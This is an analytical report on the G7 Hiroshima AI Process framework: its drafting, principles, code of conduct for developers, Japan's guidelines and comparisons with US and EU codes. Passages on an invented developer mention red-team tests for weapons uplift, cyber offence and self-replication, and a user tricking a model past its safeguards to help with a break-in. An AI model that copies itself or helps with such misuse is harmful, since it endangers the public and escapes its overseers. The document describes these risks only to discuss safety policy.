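# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023

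## How the G7 reached the framework and how Japan presented it

The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework is a set of international guidelines on artificial intelligence agreed by the Group of Seven (G7). It has four elements: a report on generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it, and a programme of joint projects. The G7's digital and technology ministers adopted the framework on 1 December 2023, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks that the leaders ordered at the summit Japan hosted in Hiroshima that May.

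*G7 Hiroshima Summit 2023* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024) lists the G7's members as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, in order of presidency, together with the European Union. The presidency changes every January, and the country holding it chairs the year's meetings and hosts the summit. Japan held it in 2023 and Italy in 2024. Two other bodies took part in the talks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does policy research for its mostly wealthy member states, wrote the report on generative AI. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which the Government of Japan describes as an international public-private partnership, joined the ministers' meetings and supports the projects.

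Two terms recur throughout the documents. An "AI actor" is anyone with a role in the life of an AI system, including its designers, developers, providers, deployers and users. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model is an AI actor, and so is a student who types a question into a chatbot. "Advanced AI systems" is a looser term. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses it for the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems (which produce text, images or sound). The definition has no numerical threshold for computing power, users or test scores, so an organisation has to judge for itself whether its system qualifies. What qualifies also changes as the technology advances, and a model at the front of the field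 in 2023 would hardly count by late 2026.

### From Takasaki to the leaders' endorsement

The G7 began discussing AI principles in 2016. It took up generative AI on 29 and 30 April 2023, when its digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, in Japan's Gunma prefecture. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they planned further talks on generative AI and listed governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics. They wanted the OECD to analyse policy and GPAI to run practical projects, and this division of labour lasted through the year.

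The leaders took up the plan at Hiroshima on 20 May. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive told lawmakers in Washington the same week that regulating AI was essential. The leaders' mandate, which Kirton (2025) reproduces in *G7 AI Governance*, shows that they only tasked ministers with setting up a working group "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" and did not yet ask for principles or a code.

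Much of the push to go further came from Japan. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a report from the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, credits Prime Minister Kishida Fumio with proposing the process and reports that he put an adviser, Murai Hideki, in charge of a team from several ministries. Japan's AI Strategy Council published a plan for the months ahead on 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline for the *G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. Meanwhile, the OECD was compiling its report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), from a questionnaire to G7 members.

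In their statement of 7 September 2023, the G7 ministers listed the four elements they would adopt in December, although only the OECD report was finished. They published ten provisional principles for developers, committed to turning them into a code for the leaders to discuss, and aimed to have a "comprehensive policy framework", with principles for all AI actors, by the end of the year. Kishida announced the timetable on 9 October at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-sponsored conference in Kyoto. As Arab News reported in *G-7 to draw up AI code of conduct this autumn* (2023), the guidelines and code for developers were due in the autumn, and guidelines that also covered users were due by year-end. Japanese officials used the forum to collect opinions from developers and researchers.

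The G7 delivered the first half of that plan on 30 October 2023, when its leaders issued a statement welcoming eleven guiding principles for developers and the code of conduct built on them. The leaders also told ministers to speed up work on the framework, include project-based cooperation in it, and write a work plan by the end of the year.

The ministers met again by video on 1 December. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the session lasted two and a quarter hours, with Suzuki Junji, the communications minister, chairing the part on AI and Kono Taro, the digital minister, chairing the part on cross-border data flows. Representatives of all seven countries, the EU, the OECD and GPAI took part. The leaders endorsed the framework at their own video conference on 6 December.

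| Element | 7 September | 30 October | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report | Published | No change | Included by reference |
| Guiding principles | Ten provisional principles for developers | Eleven final principles for developers | The eleven extended to all AI actors, with a twelfth |
| Code of conduct | Promised | Published | Included by reference |
| Project-based cooperation | Outlined | Leaders ask for it in the framework | Set out with named projects |

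Half of the framework was already public when the ministers adopted it. By their own account, they introduced two new elements on 1 December, the principles for all AI actors and project-based cooperation, though neither was entirely new. The principles for all actors repeat the October list and add one on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. The ministers had already mentioned the projects in their September statement, where they welcomed the best known of them, a competition for ideas to build trust in the age of generative AI. In December, they mainly extended the guidance from developers to all other AI actors and combined the existing pieces under one name.

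### The December statement and its legal status

The framework is in an attachment to the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023. In the body of the statement, the ministers first endorse the framework and list its elements, then set out the "Work Plan to advance Hiroshima AI Process". The attachment has a short text on each of the four elements and is followed by an annex with the twelve principles. The OECD report and the code appear only as links in the footnotes.

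The work plan is thus separate from the framework's four elements. It covers the G7's next steps under Italy's presidency, which were to win over other governments, press developers to commit to the code, continue the joint projects, and open a website listing the organisations that had committed. In the plan, the ministers also promised to "develop proposal to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms", in consultation with the OECD and others, to help organisations stay accountable. This committed them only to drafting a proposal, and the introduction to the October code already contained nearly the same sentence. The G7 followed up in 2024 by asking the OECD to develop a way of monitoring how organisations apply the code, as the OECD recounts in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

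Legally, the whole package is a political declaration. The G7 is an informal group, and no parliament had to ratify what the ministers and leaders agreed. The code is described in its own text as "voluntary guidance", and the ministers "encourage" AI actors to follow the principles and "call on" developers to commit to the code. A company that ignores both breaks no law and faces no penalty. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, classify such guidelines as "soft law", meaning norms with some political or reputational weight that nobody can enforce.

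The ministers also recognised at Takasaki in April that members could use different policy instruments to pursue the shared goal of trustworthy AI. They repeated the point almost word for word on 1 December, and so did the leaders on 6 December. The September statement is more explicit, saying that a jurisdiction may put the principles into effect through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture.

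The G7 members probably could not have agreed on anything stricter, because they differed on how to regulate AI. The EU was close to finishing its AI Act, a binding law that applies across industries, and Canada's parliament was considering a similarly broad bill. Habuka and Socol de la Osa contrast these with the approaches of Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day the G7 released its code, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. According to the Yomiuri report, the governments reached the December agreement despite their different positions on regulation because they shared an alarm about false information, with elections due in 2024 in Taiwan, the European Union and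 the United States. The report concludes that each country would still have to make its own rules. The G7 had assumed this in the code, which called on organisations to follow it while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" arrangements.

### Japan's claims for the result

Kishida described the framework to his fellow leaders in stronger terms. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), he called it a landmark and said that the G7 had, "for the first time globally", set out in full "the rules to be followed" by everyone concerned. He added that the process was not over and that he wanted to take its results to the countries of the Global South and to the private sector. The ministry repeated the "landmark" sentence almost word for word, as its own statement, in its yearbook for 2024.

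The phrase "rules to be followed" does not fit the text well. The ministry's English summary gives Kishida's remarks in indirect speech, so some of the firmness may come from the summary or its translation. But the Japanese government used similar language in a 2024 publicity article, which described the code as a list of actions that developers "must abide by". The code does not support that wording, because it offers voluntary guidance. It would be fairer to say that the G7 wrote down what it expects of developers and asked them to agree. Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, judged the binding language "relatively weak" and noted that the G7 had attached no specific funding to it, for either safety research or security. She found the provisions on public reporting and on marking AI-generated content the most concrete.

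In the same publicity article, the Japanese government made the broadest of several claims that the framework was a first, calling it the "world's first international framework" and even the first international effort to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The G7's own evidence shows that this is wrong. The OECD adopted its AI Principles, guidance for trustworthy AI, in 2019, and the G7 drafted both the guiding principles and the code to build on them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

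The ministers made a narrower claim, calling the outcome the "first successful international framework" to deal with the effects of advanced AI through both principles and a code of conduct. The leaders used nearly the same wording. The OECD Principles are not a counterexample to this narrower claim, because they predate the spread of generative AI and have no accompanying code for developers. A closer comparison is the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, which a wider group of governments, including China, agreed to at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration came a month before the G7 framework, so the framework was not the first international agreement on advanced AI. However, the declaration was not a code of conduct, and the G7 had published its principles and code two days before the summit opened.

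Only a narrow version of the claim is accurate. The G7 was the first group of governments to agree on a set of principles together with a code of conduct written specifically for the developers of advanced AI, and it did this on 30 October, not in December. The code was a first only at the international level, because American companies had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in July. Inflection AI presented the G7 code as building on those commitments in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. China had binding rules for generative AI services from August, so Kishida's claim of "rules" for "the first time" is doubtful unless "globally" means "by several countries together". Nobody could have known on 1 December whether "successful" was accurate, because the principles for all actors were only a few hours old.

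Japan's boast about speed is better founded. Matsuo Yutaka, a professor at the University of Tokyo who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, thought it extremely important that the G7 had a common framework just seven months after launching the process. The ministers finished a little over six months after the Hiroshima mandate, and the documents for developers were ready in just over five. The EU's AI Act had been under discussion since the European Commission presented its draft in 2021. But the G7 had an easier task, because a non-binding text is much easier to agree on and the drafters could start from the OECD Principles. The government concedes in its article that the wording is somewhat abstract so that parties with different views can accept it. Matsuo's praise was also measured, as he considered it a great achievement to have got "a certain level of specificity" into the code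 while building a consensus.

Matsuo, who was hardly neutral as the head of a government council, also said that Japan tends to favour the development and use of AI but works actively on safety, which puts it in "the middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulation. This is a plausible description of Japan's role as chair in 2023, because the framework leaves room for both a European law and American voluntary commitments, and a country committed to neither was well placed to broker it. But Japan was not really in the middle on the choice of policy instruments. Habuka and Socol de la Osa group it with the United States and the United Kingdom, in contrast to the EU and Canada with their broad statutes.

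### AI on the leaders' agenda, and later scores

The framework was a small part of the G7 leaders' business on 6 December 2023. Their statement begins with Ukraine and the war in Gaza and turns to digital matters last, just before the conclusion. *The Performance of the G7 Leaders' December Virtual Summit* (Kirton and Warren, 2023), written for the G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto that tracks the promises of G7 summits, counts 108 commitments in the statement. Regional security accounted for 37 and digital matters for four. Three of those four concerned AI: to continue international discussions on its governance, to advance the Hiroshima process according to the work plan, and to address AI under the Italian presidency. The fourth was about data flows.

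The count somewhat understates the place of AI in the meeting, because Kirton and Warren include only promises about the future, not endorsements of finished work. In the foreign ministry's summary of the call, AI comes directly after Ukraine and the Middle East and ahead of climate and economic security. Still, the call covered all five subjects in about an hour and a half, so the leaders can have spent only a few minutes on the framework. The ministers and their officials did the detailed work.

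Kirton and Warren also reported a forecast from the group's statistical model that members would comply with 86% of the digital commitments made that day. Later scores are higher, but they are for commitments made at the Hiroshima summit in May. In *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, Hazra and Bisagni (2024) assessed 20 of that summit's 653 commitments. None of the 20 was about AI, and the one digital commitment among them, on trust in the digital ecosystem, scored 94%. Kirton later listed a score of 100% for the leaders' mandate to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. Before the 2026 summit at Évian, Nancy Scott wrote for the group that compliance with the 2023 digital commitments was 97%, the average of those two scores.

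A perfect score for the mandate means that ministers held the talks they were told to hold. The group's researchers grade what governments do, and a government can fully keep a promise to discuss generative AI without any company changing how it builds or tests a model.

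## The OECD report and the guiding principles for all AI actors

The G7 drafted its guiding principles after surveying its members about generative AI. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), an article on international AI rules from the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, reports that Japan, as chair, sent members a questionnaire in June 2023 and asked the OECD to analyse the replies. The OECD compiled its report in July and August, in time for the ministers' meeting on 7 September.

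### What G7 members told the OECD

In the first chapter, the OECD used its own data to trace the development of generative AI. In the second, it analysed the questionnaire, in which governments set out the opportunities and dangers they saw. The governments also suggested joint projects, such as research into recognising AI-generated disinformation.

Every respondent named disinformation and the associated manipulation of opinion as a risk. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner described the same ranking to parliament in late 2023, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, and put bias and discrimination after privacy. The G7 ministers' summary of the report adds transparency, security and safety.

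Members agreed just as widely on the benefits of AI. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that all of them named productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global problems among the greatest opportunities. They also stressed health care and the climate.

These results are a rough guide to what governments thought. At most eight members could reply (the seven countries and the EU), so a single different answer could have changed the order below first place. Most of the harms they ranked highest were already visible. In a separate 2023 survey, the OECD's expert group on the future of AI raised more distant concerns. The experts ranked the lack of robust methods for keeping AI systems in line with human values among the most important future risks. They disagreed about the loss of human control, which some rated among the most important risks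 and others among the least.

The OECD called its report and the questionnaire results "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends from the first half of 2023. Governments received the questionnaire about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In December the ministers allowed for later changes by promising to keep the principles under review, but they set no date for a revision and did not plan to repeat the survey.

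### The eleven principles of October 2023

The table groups the eleven principles in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and matches them to the concerns and opportunities in the OECD report. The G7 did not publish such a mapping, so the last column is based on a comparison of the two documents' wording.

| Group | Principles, in short | Related entries in the OECD report |
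|---|---|---|
| Risk and misuse | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. 2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. | Safety |
| Disclosure and incident sharing | 3. Publish what a system can do, what it cannot do and what it is suitable for. 4. Share information and report incidents. | Transparency |
| Governance and security | 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk and privacy. 6. Guard against physical, cyber and insider threats. | Privacy, security |
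| Content provenance | 7. Help users to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible. | Disinformation |
| Research and social benefit | 8. Put research on societal, safety and security risks first. 9. Put systems for problems such as climate change, health and education first. | Safety; health care and climate (as opportunities) |
| Standards and data | 10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them. 11. Manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property. | Intellectual property, privacy, fairness |

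Most of the concerns have a counterpart in the October document, but the match is uneven. Disinformation was the only risk that every member named, yet the word does not appear in the document. Principle 7 deals with it indirectly, through techniques such as watermarking, which means embedding a signal in a text, image or recording to show that a machine made it. According to 上河辺, GPAI proposed in July 2023 that developers of foundation models should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting their models' output before they could release them. The G7 asked developers only to "endeavor" to build such tools. It had a practical reason for caution, since the OECD cites research suggesting that no reliable detection method exists, even with watermarks.

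The ministers' provisional list of September had no principle on intellectual property, although most respondents had raised the issue. The ministers said only that they would keep considering copyright and data protection. The eleventh principle, added in October, covers intellectual property, but its explanatory text does little more than call for "appropriate transparency" about training data and for compliance with existing law. It does not resolve the disputes over copyrighted training material. Between September and October, the G7 also dropped environmental risks from the principle on research.

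All G7 members hoped AI would improve productivity and entrepreneurship, but no principle is dedicated to these goals. There is also no principle dedicated to human control of AI, though under principle 4 developers should share information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones.

The firmest wording in the October document is in its introduction, outside the numbered list. There the G7 states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, or seriously endanger people's safety, security or human rights, and calls such uses "not acceptable". The ministers did not repeat this passage in the December principles, but they encouraged all AI actors to read the October document.

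### What the ministers added in December

The October document already contained a sentence extending the principles to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The G7 developed that sentence into a separate text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, under which everyone involved in the design, development, deployment, provision or use of advanced AI should apply the eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms". The ministers recognised that only developers can carry out some elements, but did not specify which ones.

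The twelfth principle is about trustworthy and responsible use. AI actors should look for opportunities to improve their own digital literacy, training and awareness and, where appropriate, other people's. This includes learning how advanced AI can worsen existing risks, such as disinformation, or create new ones. The ministers also encourage the relevant actors to cooperate and share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

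Habuka and Socol de la Osa treat the twelfth principle as the one for use and the other eleven as principles for design, development, deployment and provision. The G7 ministers, however, explicitly applied the eleven to use as well. The twelfth differs in that AI actors "should follow" it without the general qualifier about relevance. Its requirements are mild, since AI actors need only "seek opportunities" to learn, and the ministers only encourage sharing information.

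In the body of the framework, outside the list of principles, the G7 ministers also wrote that users of open-source advanced AI "are not exempt from the intended application of the relevant principles". Open-source here means roughly that the developer has published the model for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer may be unable to see what people do with such a model, so the user is often the only one who can watch for misuse. The ministers therefore had good reason to include the sentence, though they again did not specify which principles are "relevant".

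### An invented example: a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot that books appointments and answers patients' questions about symptoms, using a language model that runs on another company's servers. Nurses check some of the conversations. The hospital, the company, the nurses and the patients would all be AI actors in the G7's sense.

Some tasks clearly fall to the company that developed the model. It should test the model before release (principle 1) and publish the model's capabilities and limits clearly enough for the hospital to interpret the answers (principle 3). It should also protect the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training (principle 6), and check the quality of the training data (principle 11). The hospital couldn't do any of this because it doesn't have access to the weights or the data.

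The hospital's responsibilities begin when it puts the chatbot into service. It should use the model as the developer intended and watch for incidents and misuse (principle 2). It should publish a privacy policy that covers what patients type (principle 5), control access to its own systems (principle 6) and protect patients' data (principle 11). The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (explanatory text to principle 7).

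The twelfth principle matters most for the nurses. They should learn where the chatbot tends to go wrong and report any problems they notice. The hospital should look for ways to train them.

The division is less clear when something goes wrong. Suppose the company has listed diagnosis as an unsuitable use, and the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home. The company tested the model in general, but the hospital knew that patients would describe their symptoms to it. Principle 1 covers testing by both, and the G7 does not say who should have tested this particular use. If the hospital had adjusted the model with its own records, it might count as a developer, but the principles give no criterion for deciding this. The hospital would probably learn of the error first, but only the company could retrain the underlying model. Yet principle 4 concerns incident reporting "among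 organizations developing advanced AI systems", including with industry and others, and sets no deadline and names no body to receive the report.

If the hospital downloaded an open-source model, it would have to do more of the work itself. It would hold the weights and have to secure them, and the original developer might never hear of the error.

The contract between the hospital and the company, along with existing law, would have to settle much of this. 上河辺 reports that in June 2023 the G7's data protection authorities insisted that developers and providers of generative AI must comply with the laws already in force. In the same month, Japan's privacy regulator cautioned OpenAI about acquiring sensitive personal information. For patients' privacy, at least, the principles add little to duties that regulators can already enforce.

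### Who decides what is appropriate

The hospital case supports an objection to the December text. If each actor applies the principles only when they are "relevant and appropriate", and nobody else judges relevance, each actor can decide what applies to it. The company and the hospital could each regard medical testing as the other's responsibility, and both could say in good faith that they follow the principles. The wording does little to settle whose responsibility it is, since the twelve principles are general and, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe, come without detailed guidance.

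A single list for everyone from model developers to students needs some qualifier, since it would be absurd to ask a nurse to secure model weights or fund safety research. The G7 ministers also gave a standard for applying the qualifier, under which how much an actor should do depends on how risky the system is and what part the actor plays in it. This adds the actor's role to the risk-based approach. A chatbot that discusses chest pain is riskier than one that only books appointments, so a hospital that tested both equally lightly would fall short of the standard.

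The reply is right that a qualifier is needed, but it does not address the complaint about who applies it. Outsiders can cite the hospital's role and risk to criticise it, but under the principles the hospital still assesses both. This matters little in a voluntary text, because an actor that wanted to avoid a principle could ignore it. The vagueness becomes a bigger problem if governments copy the principles into binding rules.

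### Japan's guidelines and its AI law

The ministers expected some use of that kind, writing that the principles "can inform" their policymaking as they develop more lasting or detailed rules. Japan is a favourable case for testing this because it chaired the talks and had been drafting its own AI guidelines since 2016. Some of the influence therefore ran from Japan to the G7.

In April 2024, Japan published its AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three older sets of guidance. In an English edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the guidelines as "soft laws without any legally binding force". Work on them had begun before the G7 finished its principles. 上河辺 describes an outline from September 2023 that had separate guidance for five groups, from developers of algorithms to people who use AI at work. The ministry later divided the guidelines among three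 groups: developers, providers and business users.

The guidelines openly use the G7's work. A section for those involved in advanced AI systems follows the common principles for all businesses, and in one edition the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives it the full title of the G7's principles for all AI actors. The code of conduct appears in the material for developers. The section on advanced AI systems remains, under the Hiroshima name, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), published on 31 March 2026.

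The Japanese ministries, however, wrote their guidelines for businesses, whereas the G7 addressed users of every kind, including individuals. The ministries also added practical help in appendices. Minoda (2026), in *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*, explains that these cover the "how", with examples of AI services and governance structures. The appendices include checklists and hypothetical cases involving several actors at once, which is the kind of guidance the hospital and its supplier would need.

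The connection to Japan's legislation is looser. In February 2024, the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law on advanced foundation models with a significant impact on society, a subject close to the G7's. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list the proposal among the efforts to regulate such models. The AI Act of May 2025, included in the timeline of Japan's AI governance in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), mainly promotes the development and use of AI. Its Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. The article does not name the Hiroshima principles, though they can qualify as such norms.

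A Japanese business therefore breaks no law by disregarding the Hiroshima section of the guidelines. It may still face some legal risk, because non-binding documents can serve as a reference in private contracts and influence decisions on civil liability, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out about the G7's code.

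## The code of conduct for developers of advanced AI

The code of conduct has the same eleven headings as the October principles. Under each heading, the G7 described actions for developers in anywhere from a few lines to more than a page. The twelfth principle has no counterpart in the code. Besides companies, the G7 listed universities, civil society groups and public bodies among the organisations that may endorse the code.

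The code covers some actions in more detail than others. Action 1, on finding and reducing risks, lists seven dangers to look for, and action 3 lists what to publish. Action 11 covers training data, privacy and copyright in four short paragraphs.

### An invented developer, from training to release

Larch, an invented company, is training a language model to write software and operate a computer on its own. Its managers have endorsed the code and want to follow it.

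Most of the work before release comes under action 1. During training, Larch should try to keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that testers can find the source of a fault. It should test the model in a secure environment at several checkpoints, especially before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 names one method, red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Larch should then reduce the risks they find and document the whole process.

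The testers should pay attention to seven risks "as appropriate". The examples in the last column of the table, which show what Larch might do, are invented because the G7 did not prescribe any particular test.

| Risk | What the G7 describes | What Larch might do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A system makes such weapons easier to develop, acquire or use, including for non-state actors | Measure whether the model helps novices more than a search engine does |
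| Offensive cyber capability | A system finds or exploits software vulnerabilities | Give the model programs with known flaws |
| Health and safety | A system with tools controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure | Connect the model to a simulated water plant |
| Self-replication | A model copies itself or trains other models | See whether the model can copy itself within a sealed network |
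| Harm to society, communities and individuals | Bias, discrimination and breaches of law, including privacy law | Compare answers about job applicants who differ only in name |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Disinformation and harm to privacy | Ask for fake news reports about an election |
| Chain reactions | One event sets off others that affect up to a whole city, field of activity or community | Work through a case in which one fault reaches every customer at once |

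The categories overlap. Privacy appears in two, and the last describes the size of a disaster, which any of the other six could cause. In the entry on cyber capability, the G7 noted that such abilities can be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include in a system. This matters to Larch because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities does not automatically fail.

Under action 3, Larch should publish a transparency report when it releases the model and for every significant new release. The report should cover the safety, security, societal and human rights evaluations, the model's capabilities and important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness and privacy, and the results of red-teaming. Larch should keep the report up to date and make it clear enough for customers to interpret the model's output. The G7 did not define "significant", so Larch itself would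 decide whether an update that lets the model work unsupervised for much longer needs a new report.

After release, Larch should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse (action 2). The G7 encourages it to consider rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bounties or contests. If a customer tricks the model into helping with a break-in at a bank, Larch should share what it learns about the bypassed safeguards with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities (action 4). It should also join or set up a body that develops shared safety standards.

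The remaining actions apply throughout. Larch should publish its governance and risk management policies and train its staff in them (action 5). It should store the model's weights securely, limit access to them and run a programme to detect insider threats (action 6). Where technically feasible, it should attach a watermark or other record of origin to the model's output (action 7). This record should identify the model but need not identify the user. Larch should also invest in safety research (action 8), prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change and disease (action 9), and contribute to technical standards (action 10). Under action 11, it might test whether the model leaks confidential data, and the G7 encourages it to adopt safeguards for copyright.

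### How firm the wording is

The G7 used verbs of different strengths, and the strongest do not go with the most demanding tasks. In actions 1 and 8, organisations "commit" to devote attention to the seven risks, work with others to reduce them, carry out and invest in safety research, and invest in mitigation tools. The first of these four commitments is easy to fulfil, since holding a meeting about the risks could be enough.

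The code uses "should" for secure testing, transparency reports and the protection of weights, although outsiders could check these far more easily than "attention" to risks. It uses "are encouraged" for bounties, incident records, technical standards, data quality and copyright safeguards. Its only "must" applies to states, which must meet their existing obligations under human rights law.

Qualifiers soften many of the verbs further. Under action 2, for example, organisations should monitor their systems "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk". The G7 qualified this duty twice without defining either qualifier, though some flexibility makes sense in a text for both large companies and university laboratories.

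The code sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, at which extra precautions begin. It also sets no deadlines for publishing transparency reports or sharing news of an incident. Developers don't have to achieve a particular test result before releasing a model, or halt development if the results are alarming. The closest provision to a halt is in action 3, under which transparency reports should include red-teaming done to evaluate a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". That wording implies that somebody decides whether the system is fit, but the decision is left to the developer. If the developer's testers found that a model gave real help with a nerve agent and no safeguard worked reliably, none of the eleven actions would call for withholding the model.

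### Whether "not acceptable" is a usable test

The G7 came closer to a prohibition in the introduction to the code, where it repeated the statement from the October principles that developing or deploying AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" is "not acceptable". On a natural reading, Larch should not release the model that helps with nerve agents.

The sentence works for flagrant cases like that one, and for a company that sells a system to terrorists. It is much less useful in cases that developers are likely to dispute. The G7 did not explain how likely or severe a harm must be for the risk to be "substantial", or whether developers should judge the risk before or after they add safeguards, which can reverse the answer. The "and" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a risk must threaten safety, security and human rights all at once, though the G7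 almost certainly did not intend that.

Larch's skill at finding software flaws helps both the bank's defenders and its attackers. Under the code's list of risks, the skill may be appropriate to include, but under the code's introduction it may be unacceptable. Two honest managers could read the code and reach opposite decisions about releasing Larch. Critics can quote the sentence against a reckless company, but a developer could not apply it as a test.

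### The American commitments and the European code

Much of the code's language comes from the US government. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The code's proviso about defensive cyber uses and its passages on insider threats and on what a watermark should identify appear almost word for word in the American text. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, write that the G7's principles and code drew on both EU and US drafts.

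The code's American origin probably explains why the G7 wrote that organisations "commit" to things in a document that no organisation had yet signed. In the American version, named companies were making the promises. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, threats to democracy and chain reactions to the risks, and extended watermarking from audio and images to content in general. It also weakened some parts. The American companies "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or to including AI in their existing bounty programmes, whereas the G7 only encourages organisations to consider such schemes.

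The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | EU safety chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Where models are mentioned, generative models more powerful than any then released | The "most advanced" systems, with no threshold | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations |
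| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Internal and independent external testing at several checkpoints | State-of-the-art evaluations, judged against risk tiers that the company defines |
| Incidents | Sharing information about risks | Sharing and reporting, with no deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Excessive risk | No rule on halting | General statement that some conduct is "not acceptable" | No going ahead unless the risk is acceptable |
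| Legal backing | None | None | The AI Act |

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the European text, a more exact version of the G7's sentence. Under it, Larch would have to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It would have to allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it would have to add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold or recall it if necessary. It would also send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Larch would have two days to report if the model played a part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it played a part in a death.

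Even here, Larch decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The advantage over the G7 code is that it must set that limit in advance, in measurable terms, and justify it to a regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

The binding law also gives companies a reason to sign the EU's code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. It lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can demand information,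 gain access to models or order recalls from 2 August 2026.

### The critics and the case for general wording

Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the G7 code but conclude that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They propose a second version, "HCOC 2.0", with a glossary and a method for deciding which systems count as advanced. It would also sort systems by their potential for harm, as the EU does, and give developers standard formats for transparency and incident reports. Their other suggestions include certification for high-risk systems and repeated audits.

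Malgieri and Kamath made a similar complaint a month after the G7 published the code. They wanted governments to develop common standards that properly define the "risk-based approach", and suggested identifying advanced AI companies by criteria such as computing power and the number of active users. But they also warned that technology can quickly overtake a threshold fixed in law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter later raised the same problem. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The G7 avoided this problem by setting no numerical thresholds, but this lets each developer decide whether the code applies to it.

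National governments have similar freedom, because the G7 wrote that jurisdictions may implement the actions in "their own unique approaches". A company that operates in several G7 countries could therefore face different versions of the same action, and would then benefit little from a code meant to bring the rules closer together.

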